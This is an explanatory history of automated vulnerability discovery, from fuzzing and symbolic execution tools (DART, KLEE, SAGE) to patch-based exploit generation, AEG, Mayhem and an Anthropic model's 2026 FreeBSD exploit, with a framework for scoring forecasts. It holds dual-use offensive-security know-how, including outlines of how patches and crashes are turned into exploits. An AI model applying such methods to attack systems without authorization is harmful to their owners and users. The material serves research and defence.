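# Automated vulnerability discovery: what was forecast since the 2000s and what happened

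## How machines look for software flaws, and how to judge a forecast

Automated vulnerability discovery is the use of programs to find security flaws in other programs. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner does not permit, such as revealing another user's files or giving an attacker control of the machine. People find many of these flaws by reading code and experimenting. Automated tools have helped since the early 1990s, when researchers built FUZZ, which fed random input to UNIX programs to test their reliability. From the mid-2000s the tools became more systematic, and some later wrote attacks and repairs too. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, has run two public competitions for fully automatic systems, and since 2023 researchers have used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for the same work.

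People made predictions at every stage. Some builders hoped to end attackers' long-standing advantage, while some critics feared programs that would break into one machine after another without human control. To check these predictions, readers need to know something about how the tools search for flaws and what happens to a flaw after someone finds it.

### One flaw, from mistake to installed patch

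FreeBSD is a free operating system used mostly on servers. When a FreeBSD machine shares files over a network, one of its routines checks a signature in each incoming message. To do this, it copies part of the message into a buffer, a fixed stretch of memory for temporary data. The buffer holds 128 bytes, but other data fills the first 32, leaving room for 96. The code copied up to 400 bytes, so a long enough message ran 304 bytes past the end, an error called a buffer overflow. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the flaw, then about 17 years old, with a language model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic, and report these figures in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, MIT had repaired its own copy of the same code in 2007, and FreeBSD imported an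 unrepaired copy the next year.

The memory just past such a buffer usually holds the address where the processor should continue when the routine ends. If random bytes land there, the processor jumps to a meaningless place and the system crashes. A crash can do harm, but it doesn't give the attacker control of the machine. For that the attacker needs an exploit, an input or program that uses the vulnerability to do something forbidden. Here the model strung together pieces of code already present in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that they added the attacker's key to the list of keys that open the administrator's account. The string was over 1,000 bytes long and only 200 would fit, so the model spread the attack over six messages. Two missing defenses made the attack easier. The compiler had left out the marker value that compilers often place beside a buffer to reveal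 an overflow, and FreeBSD, unlike Linux, does not randomize the position of its kernel in memory.

Many crashes never lead to a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues also describe a flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to handle video. FFmpeg numbers the slices of each video frame with a 32-bit counter but stores the numbers in a table of 16-bit entries, where the largest possible value, 65,535, also means "no slice here". In a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice gets the number 65,535, and FFmpeg can't distinguish it from an empty entry. The program then writes a few bytes outside its memory and crashes. The researchers thought it would be hard to turn this flaw into a working exploit.

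Until FreeBSD had a fix, its flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability for which the software's makers have no fix yet, usually because they do not know of it. Johnston (2026) wrote the fix on 24 March 2026. In *rpcsec_gss*, the note that accompanies it, Johnston explained that the code had never checked that the buffer was large enough, and the fix added that one check. FreeBSD (2026) released it with a security advisory on 26 March. The flaw is CVE-2026-4747 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, whose entries are called CVEs.

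At that point no server was any safer, because each administrator still had to install the update and restart. All supported versions of FreeBSD had the flaw, and the advisory offered no workaround for machines that used the faulty component. The patch window is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on most machines. It is dangerous because attackers can use the patch to find the mistake. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-4747* (2026), an entry in an online tracker, lists public exploit code for the FreeBSD flaw on 1 April, six days after the advisory.

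Six days is quick compared with how long most organisations take to install patches. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations in 2025 and found that the median time to patch a vulnerability fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, CyberScoop reported. Attackers have also become faster. The usual measure is time to exploit, the time from a vulnerability's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack, which is negative if the attack came first. The average was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates it at minus seven days. The average does not describe the typical vulnerability, because it covers only those that were attacked and a few zero-days exploited secretly for a long time can lower it considerably.

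### Three ways to search a small program

The toy program below has an overflow like FreeBSD's, behind four checks, and fails on any input that begins with "bad!". It closely resembles an example in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017).

```
1   set aside a buffer of 96 bytes
2   read four characters: c1, c2, c3, c4
3   if c1 is "b":
4       if c2 is "a":
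5           if c3 is "d":
6               if c4 is "!":
7                   copy 400 bytes into the buffer
8                   print "copied"
9   print "done"
10  stop
```

Fuzzing means running a program on a large number of generated inputs and watching for crashes. The simplest fuzzers pick inputs at random and don't use the results of earlier runs. Four characters with 256 possible values each give 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, combinations, and only one of them reaches line 7 of the ten-line program. A random fuzzer will need about 4.3 billion tries on average to find it, which takes about 50 days at a thousand runs a second.

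Coverage-guided fuzzing records which parts of the program each run reaches, using small counters that the fuzzer inserts into the program. The fuzzer starts from an input such as "good" and changes it slightly at random. Most of the changed inputs take the same route as before, and the fuzzer discards them. An input that reaches a new part, such as "bood", which passes line 3, goes into a pool for further changes. Suppose each change replaces one of the four characters with a random value. The chance of choosing the right position is 1/4 and the right value 1/256, so each step forward takes 1,024 tries on average. Four steps take about 4,096 tries, or four seconds at the same speed.

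That is the ideal case, because it assumes the fuzzer moves on as soon as it makes progress. AFL, the best-known fuzzer of this type, spent a roughly fixed effort on each saved input. Böhme and colleagues calculated that if AFL made 65,536 tries per saved input, it would need about 262,000 tries to solve the example, still over ten thousand times fewer than random guessing.

Symbolic execution runs the program on unknowns instead of concrete values and records the condition for going each way at every branch. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) dates the idea to the mid-1970s. The conditions for reaching line 7 are c1 = "b", c2 = "a", c3 = "d" and c4 = "!". A second program, called a constraint solver, looks for values that satisfy all the conditions, and here it returns "bad!" at once. Many practical tools combine this method with ordinary runs.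 Such a tool would run the program on "good", detect that the first check failed, solve for an input that passes it, and run again. It would go from "good" to "bood", "baod", "badd" and "bad!", which takes five runs and four small equations.

The methods differ most when a program compares a whole 32-bit number in a single step. *DART*, a 2005 paper by Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, uses the example of a function that fails if 2x = x + 10. Their tool first tried x = 269,167,349, which did not trigger the error. It recorded the condition that had kept it from the error, reversed it, solved the resulting equation and triggered the error on the second run with x = 10. A random fuzzer has one chance in 2^32 on each try. A basic coverage-guided fuzzer does little better, because the comparison succeeds or fails as a whole and the fuzzer has no partly correct input to save and build on.

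Symbolic execution is slow, though. Fuzzers can run several orders of magnitude more tests in the same time, and solvers handle some kinds of arithmetic poorly. The number of routes through a program is a worse problem. In *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing*, Godefroid, Levin and Molnar used a similar program that makes all four checks whatever the outcome of each and fails if three or more match. Four independent checks give 16 routes, and twenty would give more than a million. Researchers call this growth path explosion.

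Researchers classify these tools as black-box (fuzzers that use no information about a program's internals), white-box (tools that use symbolic execution) or grey-box (coverage-guided fuzzers). *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey, notes that the boundaries between these categories are not always clear.

All fuzzers depend on some visible sign of failure, usually a crash. A login page that lets in the wrong person does not crash, so a fuzzer would miss the flaw. Language models search more like a human expert. In Carlini and colleagues' set-up, the model reads the source code, identifies a possible flaw, runs the program to test for it, and writes a report with an input that triggers it. The model can also compare what the code does with what its programmers evidently intended, so it can find flaws like the faulty login page, though such flaws are harder to confirm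 than crashes.

### Why one tool serves both attacker and defender

All these methods produce much the same thing, an input that makes a program misbehave. The program's maintainers can use it to reproduce and fix the fault, while an attacker can use it to start building an exploit. The search works the same way whoever runs it. Carlini and colleagues recall early worries that large-scale fuzzing would help attackers find vulnerabilities faster. They write that it did, but that fuzzers have since become a standard part of how open-source projects protect themselves.

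In 2016, however, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, pointed out that an attacker may need only one vulnerability, so a defender who has fixed a hundred can still lose to the next. EFF thought automatic search might offset this advantage, because defenders could scan all their exposed software and get help fixing it. But it also noted that many household and industrial devices cannot be updated remotely or no longer get updates from their makers, which means a newly found flaw in them is useful only to attackers.

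Even where software can be updated, finding a flaw is only the start of the defender's work. Someone must confirm the flaw, write a repair that breaks nothing else, release it and get it installed. When DARPA announced the first of its competitions in 2013, it called this an "artisanal approach" that could take months. Faster search does not speed up the later steps and may create a backlog, so a tool can be excellent at finding flaws and still leave defenders no safer for some time. When Carlini and colleagues published in April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that the new model had found. That low rate was due as much to the queue as to the maintainers, because most of the finds were only weeks old and people were checking the most serious ones by hand before reporting them.

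### How to score a forecast

Forecasts about these tools therefore need sorting before anyone can score them. Some are about ability (what a tool will be able to do), some are about spread (who will use it), and some are about effect (what will change for attackers and defenders). One kind of forecast can come true without the others. For example, a laboratory may build a machine that writes exploits, as predicted, but criminals may ignore it for ten years because stolen passwords are cheaper.

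DARPA's 2013 announcement contains two of these kinds of forecast. DARPA predicted that the first generation of automatic defenders would be no match for human experts. This ability forecast is fairly easy to test, since the final was due in 2016 and a contest against people could settle it. DARPA also said that the technology "may someday overturn today's attacker-dominated status quo". This effect forecast has no date and no measure of what overturning would look like, and "may" allows for the possibility that it never happens.

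We first ask whether a forecast included a date, or a threshold that an outsider could check. We then assign it one of four verdicts, as of December 2026.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Right | What it described happened, by the date if it gave one |
| Right but early | It happened, but later than the forecaster said |
| Wrong | The date passed and it has not happened, or the opposite did |
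| Too vague to test | No observation could settle the matter |

A forecast stays open until its date passes. One with a clear threshold but no date can come true but can never be judged wrong. For example, EFF predicted in 2016 that tools that automatically write and launch exploits would begin to appear, but it gave no date. Such a forecast can be judged "right", but it deserves less credit than one that could have failed.

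Only a long run of probability forecasts can show whether the probabilities were accurate. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* gives the example of a prediction market that put the chance of the US Supreme Court striking down President Obama's health-care law at 75%. The court upheld the law, and a prominent journalist called the forecast wrong, although it had left a 25% chance of that outcome. Forecasts made in words are even harder to judge, because people interpret the same words differently. At a workshop described in *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, people gave answers from 15% to 75% when asked what probability they understood by "a fair chance".

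Forecasters can also benefit from being vague. In a class published by Edge (2015), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, described pundits who had become skilled at seeming to make risky predictions without doing so. They describe a vivid scenario but leave out the conditions, the date and the likelihood. Such scenarios also appear in computer security, and some of the people who describe them are also looking for funding, customers or contestants.

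Vivid forecasts are also the ones that survive. Reporters quote the researcher who expects machines to replace hackers, and later writers quote the reporters. Hardly anyone records or repeats the opinion that next year's fuzzer will find somewhat more bugs than this year's, though many people in the field must have held it and been right. Counting how many of the surviving forecasts were right or wrong will therefore make researchers look rasher than they were, and the count can't be used to estimate how often the average researcher was wrong.

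## Symbolic execution and the hope of testing every path, 2005 to 2013

From 2005 several research groups tried to replace random guessing with symbolic execution. Godefroid (2010) explained why in *From Blackbox Fuzzing to Whitebox Fuzzing towards Verification*, a talk about Microsoft's tools, using the example of a 1,000-byte picture file. Such a file can have 2^8000 different contents, too many for any computer to try. But huge numbers of those files send the program down the same path, meaning the same sequence of choices at its branches. A tool that tests one file per path needs far fewer tests and can stop when it runs out of paths. Random fuzzing has no such stopping point, because any further input might crash the program.

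### Two branches, three paths

Every path has a path condition, the list of facts about the input that must hold for the program to take that path. This small program comes from the paper on DART, a tool from Bell Labs and the University of Illinois:

```
1   read two whole numbers, x and y
2   if x = y:
3       if y = x + 10:
4           crash
5   stop
```

| Path | Path condition | An input that follows it |
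|---|---|---|
| Fails line 2 | x ≠ y | x = 123,456 and y = 654,321 |
| Passes line 2, fails line 3 | x = y and y ≠ x + 10 | x = 0 and y = 0 |
| Passes both and crashes | x = y and y = x + 10 | None |

DART starts with random numbers, here 123,456 for x and 654,321 for y. The condition on line 2 is false, so DART records x ≠ y, reverses it to x = y and passes that to a constraint solver, which returns zero for both. In the second run, the condition on line 2 is true and the one on line 3 is false. DART reverses the last condition, so the solver now has to find numbers with x = y and y = x + 10. That would require 0 to equal 10, so the solver reports that no solution exists. No paths are left to test, so DART has shown in two runs that the program can never crash.

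Solvers can't handle every condition. Godefroid's talk gives the example of a program that fails if x equals hash(y), where the hash function is too complicated for the solver. The first run uses x = 33 and y = 42. During that run the program computes hash(42) and gets 567, so the tool replaces the difficult expression with that number, solves x = 567 and reaches the failure on the second run. This mixture of concrete and symbolic execution was DART's main advance. However, a tool that fixes y at 42 may miss paths that need another value. Once DART has made such a substitution, it never reports the search as complete and keeps trying new random inputs until someone stops it.

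*EXE* (Cadar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2008) describes a Stanford tool that explores the same paths differently, by splitting the run in two at each branch that depends on the input. One copy continues with the condition true and the other with it false. Before any dangerous operation, such as reading from a table, EXE also uses the solver to check whether any input that follows the current path could cause an error. An ordinary test that reads entry 3 of a ten-entry table passes. EXE would find that the same path also allows entry 10, one past the end, and would write out an input that triggers the error. For errors of this kind, a single run along a path therefore checks every value that could follow it. EXE found bugs in the BSD and Linux packet filters, in three Linux file systems and in a text-pattern library that people had already audited for security holes.

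DART's first large test was oSIP, a library of about 30,000 lines for internet telephone calls. Godefroid and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 runs for each of its roughly 600 public functions, and DART crashed 65% of them. Most of the crashes happened because DART passed a function a null pointer, and the researchers admitted that looking through the code would have revealed most of these. When they studied the results more closely, they also found that an outside attacker could crash the message parser by sending a message of more than 2.5 megabytes. They were most pleased that DART could test any program that compiles, without hand-written test code, and called this "a new powerful paradigm".

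### KLEE on Linux commands, SAGE on Windows

The Stanford group then rebuilt EXE as KLEE, which could keep many more paths in memory. In their 2008 paper *KLEE*, Cadar, Dunbar and Engler ran it on all 89 programs in GNU Coreutils, the basic commands of many Unix systems, such as `ls`. Testing the whole set meant they could not leave out failures, whereas earlier papers, including their own, had mostly reported results on a few programs the researchers had picked.

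In about an hour per program, KLEE generated tests that ran 84.5% of the lines of code, compared with 67.7% for the tests developers had built up over 15 years. It also found ten bugs, three of them from 1992 or earlier. One was in `pr`, which lays out text for printing. To decide how many spaces to write, `pr` used a remainder calculation that works only for positive numbers. A backspace in the text could make the position negative, and `pr` would then write nearly twice as many characters as its buffer could hold. Few people would think to test that, and the bug had survived in a widely used program.

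The comparison with the developers' tests favors KLEE in one respect, because the developers usually checked that a program printed the right answer, whereas KLEE looked only for crashes and similar low-level errors. Cadar and colleagues partly made up for this by comparing 67 of the commands with their versions in BusyBox, a second implementation, and using the solver to find inputs on which the two disagreed. In one case, BusyBox's `comm`, which compares files, treated two different files as identical.

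In all, they checked 452 programs with over 430,000 lines of code and found 56 serious bugs. Most of these were memory errors in small tools, and the paper describes only one as a security vulnerability. That one was a faulty check in HiStar, a research operating system, that let a malicious process access memory outside its control.

Microsoft applied the method to much larger programs. SAGE, the tool that Godefroid and colleagues presented in 2008, works on compiled programs and starts from a valid file, such as a picture or document. It records what the program does with the file and then reverses each condition on the path in turn, whereas DART reverses only the last. One slow symbolic run can produce thousands of new tests. *Billions and Billions of Constraints*, Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar's 2013 account of SAGE in daily use, gives figures for one Office program reading a 47-kilobyte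 file. The program executed about 1.5 billion instructions. SAGE drew 25,958 conditions from them, and the solver found inputs that reversed 2,980. The symbolic run took 46 minutes and the solving another 16.

In April 2007, Microsoft issued an emergency patch for the Windows code that reads animated cursors, after exploit code for a flaw there had already appeared. The team used this flaw as a test case for SAGE. Starting from an ordinary cursor file, with no information about the file format, SAGE produced a file that triggered the flaw after 7 hours 36 minutes and 7,706 tests. This is a weaker result than a new discovery because the researchers knew the code contained a flaw, but Microsoft's extensive conventional fuzzing of the same code had missed it.

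By 2013 SAGE had used over 500 machine-years of computing, and Bounimova and colleagues credit it with roughly a third of all the bugs that file fuzzing found during the development of Windows 7. SAGE usually ran last, so the other tools had missed those bugs. In his talk, Godefroid put SAGE's share at about half, after adjusting for the fact that only about two-thirds of the programs had been through it. His adjustment assumes that the remaining programs would have yielded bugs at the same rate.

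These shares are impressive, but Microsoft kept the total number of bugs confidential, so outsiders can't calculate what each bug cost to find. They also can't tell from these figures how many of the same bugs a simple fuzzer would have found with another 500 machine-years.

The builders now had larger ambitions. Cadar and colleagues' long-term goal was to "take an arbitrary program and routinely get 90%+ code coverage". Bounimova and colleagues wanted a "testing cloud" that would accept programs, explore them and report the results with very little manual work. Godefroid was the boldest, and his practical goals included "Eradicate all remaining buffer overflows in all Windows parsers" (parsers are the components that read files). He also showed a timeline "for history books", with 2015 as its last year. It began in 2000 with black-box fuzzing, continued with white-box fuzzing (symbolic execution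 of the SAGE kind) and ended with verification, meaning proof that a program has no bugs of a given type.

### Why the tools never ran out of paths

The main obstacle was path explosion. A program with 30 independent branches has 2^30 paths, about a billion. A tool running a thousand tests a second could cover them in 12 days, but 60 branches would take it more than 36 million years. Loops are worse, because a loop that runs once per input item adds a path for every possible number of items.

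KLEE's high coverage does not contradict this, because coverage counts lines rather than paths. In a program with 30 independent branches, two tests can run every line, one by passing all the checks and the other by failing them all, and leave about a billion paths untried. When Cadar and colleagues limited KLEE to one gigabyte of memory, the number of unfinished paths it held at once peaked at an average of 51,385 per Coreutils program.

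Godefroid wrote as early as 2007, in *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation*, that running every possible path "does not scale to large, realistic programs". Koushik Sen, who had built DART with him, called the explosion in the number of paths a primary challenge in a text published in 2011. He thought that larger programs would probably need more sophisticated strategies for choosing which paths to try.

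Godefroid's own remedy was to analyse each function once and reuse the result. Christakis and Godefroid (2015), in *Proving Memory Safety of the ANI Windows Image Parser*, illustrate it with a function that returns 1 for a positive number and 0 for any other. A program calls it on 100 numbers and fails if exactly three are positive. The program has 2^100 paths, but one short formula describes everything the function can do:

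(x > 0 and result = 1) or (x ≤ 0 and result = 0)

The tool writes out this formula for each of the 100 numbers, adds the condition that the results sum to 3, and has the solver find a suitable input. At most four tests then cover both outcomes of the function and both outcomes of the final check. But the solver now has to handle one long formula with many alternatives instead of many short ones, and for real functions the formulas can quickly become very large. Christakis and Godefroid still considered it an open question when this tradeoff is worthwhile.

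Some conditions are hard for any solver. DART's solver handled only linear equations, and EXE's could not handle floating-point numbers. DART's substitution trick works when a program compares x with hash(y), but it doesn't help when the program compares the hash of the entire input with a fixed number, because the solver would have to reverse the hash, which designers of cryptographic hashes try to make impossible.

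Even solvable conditions took time. Solving accounted for 92% of KLEE's running time until its builders added shortcuts, such as reusing old answers and dropping irrelevant conditions. These cut the number of questions sent to the solver to about 5% of the original. Microsoft's SAGE had less trouble with this. In about 90% of its symbolic runs, the solver averaged a tenth of a second or less per condition. But SAGE kept the search manageable partly by capping the number of times it would reverse any one branch, and Bounimova and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it miss bugs.

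Symbolic execution also has trouble with memory and the operating system. If an input determines which memory address a program reads, that address may fall in any of several objects, and KLEE has to copy the path for each one. Programs also read files and call the operating system, so a symbolic tool needs a description of every result the system might return. KLEE's builders wrote about 2,500 lines of code to describe some 40 system calls, and their simulated file system had a single directory. When they later ran KLEE briefly on a wider range of tools, including network programs, these descriptions were too incomplete for high coverage.

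SAGE avoided much of this by recording real runs, but it had to interpret the processor's instructions, of which there are over a thousand kinds. In one session, symbolic execution failed in 62% of 300 runs, and the team traced the failures to a change in Microsoft's compiler. People also had to set the parameters by hand for each new program. A coverage-guided fuzzer needs far less of this work because it simply runs the program.

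### A proof for one parser, and a supporting role elsewhere

Godefroid did get his proof for one parser, the animated-cursor code that Microsoft had patched in 2007. The code has thousands of lines in hundreds of functions, and in three months he and Maria Christakis proved that no cursor file could make it read or write outside its memory. They had to limit how often some loops could repeat, fix several overflows they found, and exclude some code that was unsafe by design. The proof also assumes that their tools had no relevant errors. Christakis and Godefroid believed it was the first such proof for an image parser in any operating system. But Windows had parsers for hundreds of file formats, and at three months each, a hundred of them would have taken the same team 25 years.

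Godefroid's talk only briefly mentioned the method that did spread, coverage-guided fuzzing. He listed a few "semi-whitebox" tools that were less sophisticated than SAGE but lighter, including Bunny-the-fuzzer. Its author, Michał Zalewski, later wrote the coverage-guided fuzzer AFL.

Symbolic execution remained useful in a narrower role, solving the exact comparisons that fuzzers cannot guess. Builders often pair the two, as in Mayhem, the winner of DARPA's 2016 contest, where fuzzing had the larger part. Other researchers added conditions for taking control of the program, so that the solver would produce exploits. More recently, builders have added language models. Atlantis, which won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in 2025, combined them with symbolic execution and fuzzing. A language model can often identify the purpose of a piece of code, which a solver cannot do, and the solver handles the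 exact arithmetic that the model may get wrong.

The forecast that symbolic execution would find serious bugs was right. In 2005 DART's developers expected it to have a particular advantage over static analyzers, which inspect code without running it, on bugs that span several functions. SAGE later found bugs in Windows that both static analysis and black-box fuzzing had missed. DART's developers deserve less credit because they set no date or threshold, but evidence supporting their forecast came within a few years.

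Symbolic execution did not become the main method, so any forecast that it would was wrong. The closest to a testable forecast was the timeline that ended with verification in 2015, and by then the proof covered one parser under stated assumptions. Godefroid's practical advice was more careful. He told his audience to use black-box and white-box fuzzing together, as Microsoft did, and the abstract of his talk called the eradication of security bugs "still a work in progress". KLEE's 90% goal had no deadline and remains open.

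Godefroid also reported fewer than five security bulletins for all the Windows 7 parsers that had been cleaned with SAGE, and thought that many attackers had probably moved on to easier targets such as Adobe's software. Windows 7 had then been on sale for only nine months, and he had no comparable set of parsers that had gone without SAGE. If attackers did move to Adobe, Windows users who opened PDFs in Adobe's reader were safer from files that exploited Windows parsers but more exposed to malicious PDFs.

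## Automatic exploits and the end of the patch window, 2008 to 2026

Symbolic execution can find an input that reaches a chosen line of a program. If a software maker has just added that line to fix a vulnerability, the input may show how to attack machines that don't have the fix yet. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues tried this on Windows and concluded that the usual way of delivering patches was unsafe. Security professionals disputed their conclusion within days, mainly over what counts as an exploit.

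### From a patch to an attack

Programmers often repair a flaw by adding a check that rejects dangerous input. An input that fails the new check will therefore probably cause trouble in the unpatched program. The researchers' textbook example uses 32-bit numbers, which go up to 4,294,967,295 and then start again from 0. An integer overflow occurs when a calculation runs past that limit by mistake.

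```
1   read a number, input
2   if input is even, set size to input + 2
3   if input is odd, set size to input + 3
4   if size is not greater than input, stop    (the patch)
5   change a block of memory to size bytes
6   use the block
```

An input of 10 gives a size of 12, as the programmer intended. An input of 4,294,967,294 gives a size of 0, so the old program shrinks the block to nothing and then uses it anyway. The program then crashes or, at worst, an attacker takes control of it. Criminals were already using a similar flaw in Internet Explorer, which a malicious web page could trigger.

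To find such numbers, the researchers first ran an existing comparison program, which lists the differences between the two versions and so reveals the new check. Their own tool then collects the conditions for reaching line 4 and failing there. For even numbers, the conditions are:

- input is even
- size = input + 2, starting again from 0 at 2^32
- size ≤ input

A constraint solver returns 4,294,967,294, the only even solution. There are two odd solutions, 4,294,967,293 and 4,294,967,295. Finally, the tool runs the old program on the solution while a monitor checks for misuse of memory. This step removes false alarms. For example, if a programmer has merely rewritten i > 10 as i − 1 > 9, the comparison program may report a new check even though both versions will behave the same.

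The method doesn't suit every patch. If a programmer fixes an overflow by enlarging the buffer, the new version has no added check for an input to fail. But many patches do add checks, including the FreeBSD fix of March 2026.

In a real program, many routes may lead to the new check, and a formula that covers all of them can be too large to solve. The researchers could instead record one ordinary run that reached the check, such as a web server answering a request taken from its log, and describe only that route. They could also combine the two methods by following a recorded run up to a certain function and describing every route from there. They needed this combination for a flaw in how Windows handled IGMP, a protocol for sending data to groups of machines. With 496 routes in the formula, the solver took at most 23 seconds. Including one more function raised the number of routes to 10,416,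 and the solver ran out of memory.

Brumley and colleagues tested five Microsoft programs and produced an input for each. The times below include comparing the two versions.

| Program with the flaw | What the input did | Fastest time |
|---|---|---|
| Web server filter (ASP.NET) | Read protected files | 28 seconds |
| Windows graphics system | Crash, then control after repeated attempts | 119 seconds |
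| PNG picture reader | Crash, then control after repeated attempts | 131 seconds |
| IGMP network code | Froze the machine | 186 seconds |
| Internet Explorer component | Crash, then control after repeated attempts | 378 seconds |

The researchers knew of no public exploit for three of these flaws. The times don't include the work of writing the tool, about 37,500 lines of code, or of finding ordinary inputs to start from.

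They concluded from these five cases that whoever got a patch first might break into most of the other machines before those machines could download it. Windows Update delivered patches gradually to avoid overloading Microsoft's servers, and an earlier study had found that it took about 24 hours for 80% of machines to check for a new one. The Slammer worm had shown that an attacker with an exploit could reach most vulnerable machines in minutes. "Those who have received a patch should be considered armed with an exploit," they wrote. *Reverse-Engineering Exploits from Patches* (Schneier, 2008) quotes a summary in which they said that attackers could "with reasonable chance, produce a working exploit within seconds" and that Microsoft should redesign Windows Update.

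One of their proposals was to send out patches in encrypted form and release a short key once most machines had downloaded them. Bambenek (2008), in *The Patch Window is Gone*, a post for the SANS Internet Storm Center, objected that such measures would only delay legitimate users, because attackers can buy Windows too. The key would at least have let everyone start at the same time, closing a gap of about a day. But organisations often take weeks to install a patch, and attackers can study it throughout that time.

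In Bambenek's title, "patch window" means the time attackers need to turn a patch into an exploit, not the time until most machines have the fix.

### One step out of five

Robert Graham, a security researcher, gave the most detailed reply in Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008). He pointed out that Brumley and colleagues did not mean a working exploit when they used the word. They had defined an exploit as any input that broke a chosen safety rule, so a crash could qualify. Graham listed five steps between a patch and a working exploit:

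1. Find the relevant differences between the two versions.
2. Find values that make the changed code go wrong.
3. Build a complete file or network message that carries those values to the right function.
4. Get the program to run the attacker's code in spite of its defenses.
5. Adapt the exploit to different versions of the target.

Graham thought the researchers had automated only the second step, which rarely took a person more than a couple of minutes. He thought the third step was usually the hardest, and that the fourth was easy about half the time but could otherwise take several days.

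This was a little unfair. The ASP.NET input disclosed protected files, so an attacker could have used it as it was, and the researchers eventually took control through three of the other flaws, but they did so by repeating the attack until the program's memory happened to have the right layout. They also started from recorded inputs that already came close to the flaw, which is a large part of Graham's third step. He was right that their tool did not replace a skilled attacker.

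Graham thought somebody probably had a working exploit for a major new flaw within 24 hours of the patch, and his company produced such exploits a couple of times a month. They were useful to defenders. When the discoverers of the flaw later used by the Blaster worm withheld the details, Graham and his colleagues compared the patched and unpatched versions, built an exploit and used it to write rules for detecting attacks. So attackers could already work from patches in 2008, and Brumley and colleagues' tool would not have made them much faster.

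### AEG and its critics

Brumley's group at Carnegie Mellon University then tried to automate more of the work. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, described a system that found flaws without a patch to guide it and wrote exploits that opened a command prompt for the attacker. The name stands for automatic exploit generation. They expressed an exploit as an input that meets two conditions at once:

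the input triggers the bug **and** the processor then runs the attacker's code

The first is an ordinary path condition of the kind KLEE solves. The second depends on details that source code does not contain. For example, copying 12 bytes into a 10-byte buffer is a mistake, but it does no damage if the compiler rounds the buffer up to 16 bytes. AEG therefore ran the compiled program on an input that triggered the bug and recorded the memory layout. It added this layout to the conditions, solved them together and ran the resulting exploit to check that a command prompt appeared. On `iwconfig`, a Linux program of about 3,400 lines for wireless settings, the whole process took less than a second.

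AEG could limit path explosion by skipping inputs too short to overflow any buffer. KLEE, which considered inputs of every length, found only one of the bugs that AEG exploited. AEG produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source projects, two of them for previously unknown flaws.

However, the system needed source code, and its exploits did not have to get past two common defenses, one that places a program's data at random addresses and one that stops the processor from running code in memory meant for data. Even so, the researchers wrote that "practical AEG fundamentally changes the perceived capabilities of attackers" and said they had disproved the belief that untrained attackers would find it hard to create zero-day exploits.

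Sean Heelan, who had built a similar system for a master's thesis at Oxford in 2009, was unimpressed by AEG. In *Misleading the Public for Fun and Profit*, a 2010 blog post about the AEG paper, he called the bugs it covered "low hanging, fuzzable fruit". He wrote that in the most basic class at Immunity, the company where he worked, people who had never seen a debugger wrote exploits of this quality within a couple of days. He argued that an untrained attacker would need about as much training to install AEG and get it running.

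Heelan also objected to the researchers' description of heap overflows as a straightforward extension. The heap is the memory that a program requests while it runs, and its layout changes as the program uses it. An exploit writer has to find a way to arrange that memory before the overflow is useful, and AEG had no method for this. Heelan thought his own system would need at least two more years of work, and would then help a skilled exploit writer rather than replace one. He also wrote that, unsurprisingly, none of the 2008 predictions about patches had come true.

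Julien Vanegue (2010) took a middle position in *Re: Automatic Exploitation Paper Peer Review*, a post to the security mailing list Dailydave. He called AEG high-quality formal research by people who were "under-educated in the area of exploitation". That seems fair. Their two conditions were an advance, but their claim about untrained attackers was wrong, because AEG worked only on exploits that beginners could already learn to write.

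The Carnegie Mellon group itself became more cautious, calling the problem "far from being solved" in *Automatic Exploit Generation* (2014). The group wrote that, as of February 2013, such tools could find buffer overflows in programs the size of common Linux utilities but typically could not reach bugs deep inside Internet Explorer or Adobe Reader. Heelan's estimate, made a little over two years before that date, had held up well. The group remained more optimistic than its critics, and noted that eight years earlier the techniques could analyse only a single function call.

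### The price of an exploit in Debian

The group's next tool, Mayhem, needed no source code, and a later version won DARPA's 2016 contest. A small trial described in *Automatic Exploit Generation* shows how few crashes lead to exploits. The group ran a simple fuzzer for 13 minutes on 1,168 programs from Debian, a version of Linux, and got 756 crashes. These came from 52 distinct bugs, and people judged that five of them could be used to take control. Mayhem wrote exploits for four of the five, taking between half a second and 28 seconds for each. It failed on the fifth because the solver couldn't handle one unnecessary condition. When the researchers removed that condition, Mayhem succeeded in less than five seconds.

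In *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting*, Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues (2014) then tested nearly every program in Debian. They added a way to combine many paths into one formula, similar in aim to Godefroid's reusable function formulas. On a small test program with 2^100 paths, the new system found the bug in 47 seconds, while KLEE, Mayhem and two other tools each failed to find it in an hour. Brumley (2018) gave larger totals for the Debian study in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*.

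| | 2014 paper | 2018 article |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 33,248 | 37,391 |
| Distinct bugs | 11,687 | 13,875 |
| Exploits that open a command prompt | 152 | 250 |
| Cost per bug | $0.28 | $0.28 |
| Cost per exploit | not given | $21 |

The $21 figure doesn't match the other numbers in its column. At 28 cents each, 13,875 bugs would cost $3,885, or about $16 for each of 250 exploits. The 2014 counts give about $21.50 per exploit, so Brumley may have combined an old price with new totals. The researchers had used their own cluster in 2014, and the 28 cents was their estimate of what the same work would have cost on Amazon's cloud.

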